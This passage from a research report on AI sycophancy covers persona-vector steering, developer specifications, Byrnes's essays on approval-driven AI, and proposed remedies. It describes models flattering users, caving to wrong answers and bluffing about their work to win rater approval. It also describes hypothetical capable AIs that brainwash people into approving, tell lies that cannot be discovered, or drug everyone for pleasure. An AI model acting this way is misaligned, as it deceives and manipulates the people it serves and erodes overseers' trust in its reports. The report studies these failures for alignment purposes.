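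*Preventive steering* takes place during training. In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Anthropic's researchers added the sycophancy direction to a model's activations while training it on data that would make it more sycophantic. Because the direction already supplied the sycophancy, the model's weights didn't have to shift as far toward it to fit the data. The researchers removed the direction after training. The resulting models were less sycophantic than they would otherwise have been, and they kept more of their general ability than models steered after training. But a single sycophancy score can't show whether agreement and praise fell together, or whether the models became too critical.

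None of these interventions was tested in cases where someone else got the credit or the user disliked praise. The results show which behaviours changed, but the motive each remedy suits can only be inferred.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec mainly describes conduct. It says the assistant should help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them, and that the facts it gives shouldn't depend on how the user phrases a question. When users ask for a critique of their work, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board.

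In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also describes motives. It wants Claude's helpfulness to come from something like generosity rather than servility, and from real care about people's long-term well-being. It also wants Claude's sense of security not to depend on approval. In this report's terms, Anthropic is asking for care and rejecting both pleasing and admiration-seeking.

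If Anthropic's approach works, it might generalise better than a rule against flattery. A model that acted as if it cared about the poet would warn her about the printing bill even if nobody had written a rule about printing bills. But the model might instead learn to describe itself as independent of approval while still flattering people. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released after the constitution, still gave some of the excessive praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured. This shows that stating a motive isn't enough to remove the behaviour, though the constitution may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how much the model would have flattered people without it.

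OpenAI's rules are easier to check because an outsider can ask the same question in two ways and compare the answers. No equally simple test would show that a model's helpfulness doesn't depend on approval, although hiding who gets the credit would be a start.

### Building approval and sympathy into an AI

The developers of a language model can't write a motive directly into its code. Byrnes studies a hypothetical future AI whose programmers could do so, at least in principle, because they would choose its reward function. It would have no Approval Reward unless they put it there, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to do that. He doesn't expect language models to develop into such a system. He thinks their imitation of people leads them to show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in humans, and he takes no side on whether this will last as they become more capable.

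*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what would happen if researchers managed to build such drives into AI. It proposes leaving out the two rewards that concern enemies, and suggests that the other two, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, would go wrong in different ways.

A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel pleasure, regardless of what they wanted for themselves. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. This would be an extreme form of pleasing people, without the restraint that Byrnes thinks Approval Reward provides in humans.

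Byrnes expects an AI with Approval Reward to be sycophantic if it wants people's approval now, and to brainwash them into approving if it wants their approval eventually. Even if a developer gave the AI a proud image of itself as a helper, he thinks it would still be sycophantic, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing someone who is wrong after they have offered to agree to disagree.

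This makes one remedy for seeking to please look risky. Rewarding a model for what users say a month later, instead of at once, gives it less reason to offer empty praise. But it would also reward a sufficiently capable system for changing what users think by then.

Byrnes also doubts that a desire for approval would still restrain an AI once it was much more powerful than the people approving of it. Human honesty seems to depend partly on a fear of being found out. He writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A very capable AI could plan lies that had no chance of discovery, so this fear would not stop it from lying.

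He also argues the other side. People sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash them. He notices, too, that he doesn't mind annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is confident he is right. He seems to want to *be* honest and correct, and that desire could survive without any risk of being caught. He concludes that an AI could have such motives but would not develop them automatically.

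Byrnes describes two ways a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. The man's friends might admire people who know about wine, or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and end up proud of being like them. Byrnes thinks an AI that learned honesty in the first way, by winning a particular person's approval, would probably learn to *come across* as honest, which would be performed candour. That is easier to learn than honesty, because how you come across immediately affects how the other person reacts.

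He therefore prefers the second way. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in clarity and telling people the truth. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and acknowledges that it resembles his own temperament. He would still give it some desire for the approval of real people, partly because it has to share its ideas with them. This is his favourite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

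*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, another of Byrnes's posts from 2026, describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would want it to do. Such an AI wouldn't lie to its supervisors or brainwash them, because they wouldn't want it to, even if they might approve after being brainwashed. It checks each action against what they would approve of, whereas a sycophant tries to make people approve. Byrnes warns that the idea sounds much simpler than it is.

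All of this rests on his reading of human psychology and his introspection, and no one has built the system he describes. When a reader suggested that an AI might fool people or alter itself to get more approval, he replied that he had "strong concerns" about Approval Reward too, but no proof that it would fail. His argument supports separate remedies to the extent that sympathy and approval fail differently. But his preferred remedy, a liking for the truth, would work against flattery from either source.

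### The case for one label

An engineer could reach the same conclusion without deciding which drive the model resembles. Sycophantic agreement and confident bluffing can both come from rewarding a rater's reaction when the rater can't tell whether the answer is true. If raters knew the right answer, they wouldn't reward the model for agreeing with a user's wrong one. If they could run a program on every relevant input, they wouldn't reward a false account of how well it works. Better checking therefore removes the reward for both failures.

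Giving models better information may also work regardless of motive. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's analysis, preference training barely affects sycophancy when the model is confident of its answer whatever the user thinks, because the model rarely produces replies that agree with the user for training to reward. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that grounding, which usually means tying a model's answer to reliable reference material, reduced sycophancy on medical questions.

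The same research found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. In conversations with several turns, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times as high for a question especially likely to elicit it as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for an especially sycophantic model as for an average model. With a single turn, the figures were 67 and 3.2. Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, but on only 1.8% to 5.5% in the other four categories. An engineer with these results would do better to improve the answers on risk factors than to investigate which approval drive the model's behavior resembles.

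Researchers can also use the single label "sycophancy" and still measure its forms separately. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats all sycophancy as a failure to keep social alignment from compromising the truth, and sorts it into forms so that developers can see which ones their training encourages. *FIGS* gives separate codes to a model that reverses its position under pressure and one that never took an independent position. Both divide sycophancy by what the model does, which an engineer can observe.

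The argument is weakest for praise. A grader can look up the capital of France but can't look up how good a poem is. Even experienced teachers agreed only moderately with Vennemeyer and colleagues about which praise was excessive. A developer who wants to reward accurate verdicts on poems must rely on someone's taste, and a model can learn to impress that person. Better evaluation is therefore least useful for praise, where the difference between seeking to please and seeking admiration is likely to matter most.

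Current evidence supports separate remedies for agreement and praise better than separate remedies for pleasing and admiration-seeking. A penalty on false agreement leaves praise alone, and steering can change either one without much effect on the other. But nobody seems to have found a remedy that works on flattery resembling one motive and fails on flattery resembling the other.

A developer could test without much difficulty whether the two failures need different remedies. They could train one copy of a model with a penalty for praising bad poems and another with a reward for matching the verdicts of a panel of experienced readers. Both copies would comment on new poems, good and bad, sometimes under another system's name and sometimes for poets who hate praise. If the first copy criticised good poems only when its own name was on the comments, the penalty would have trained it to criticise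 in order to seem candid. If the two copies did equally well in every condition, engineers could reasonably keep using a single label for both failures.
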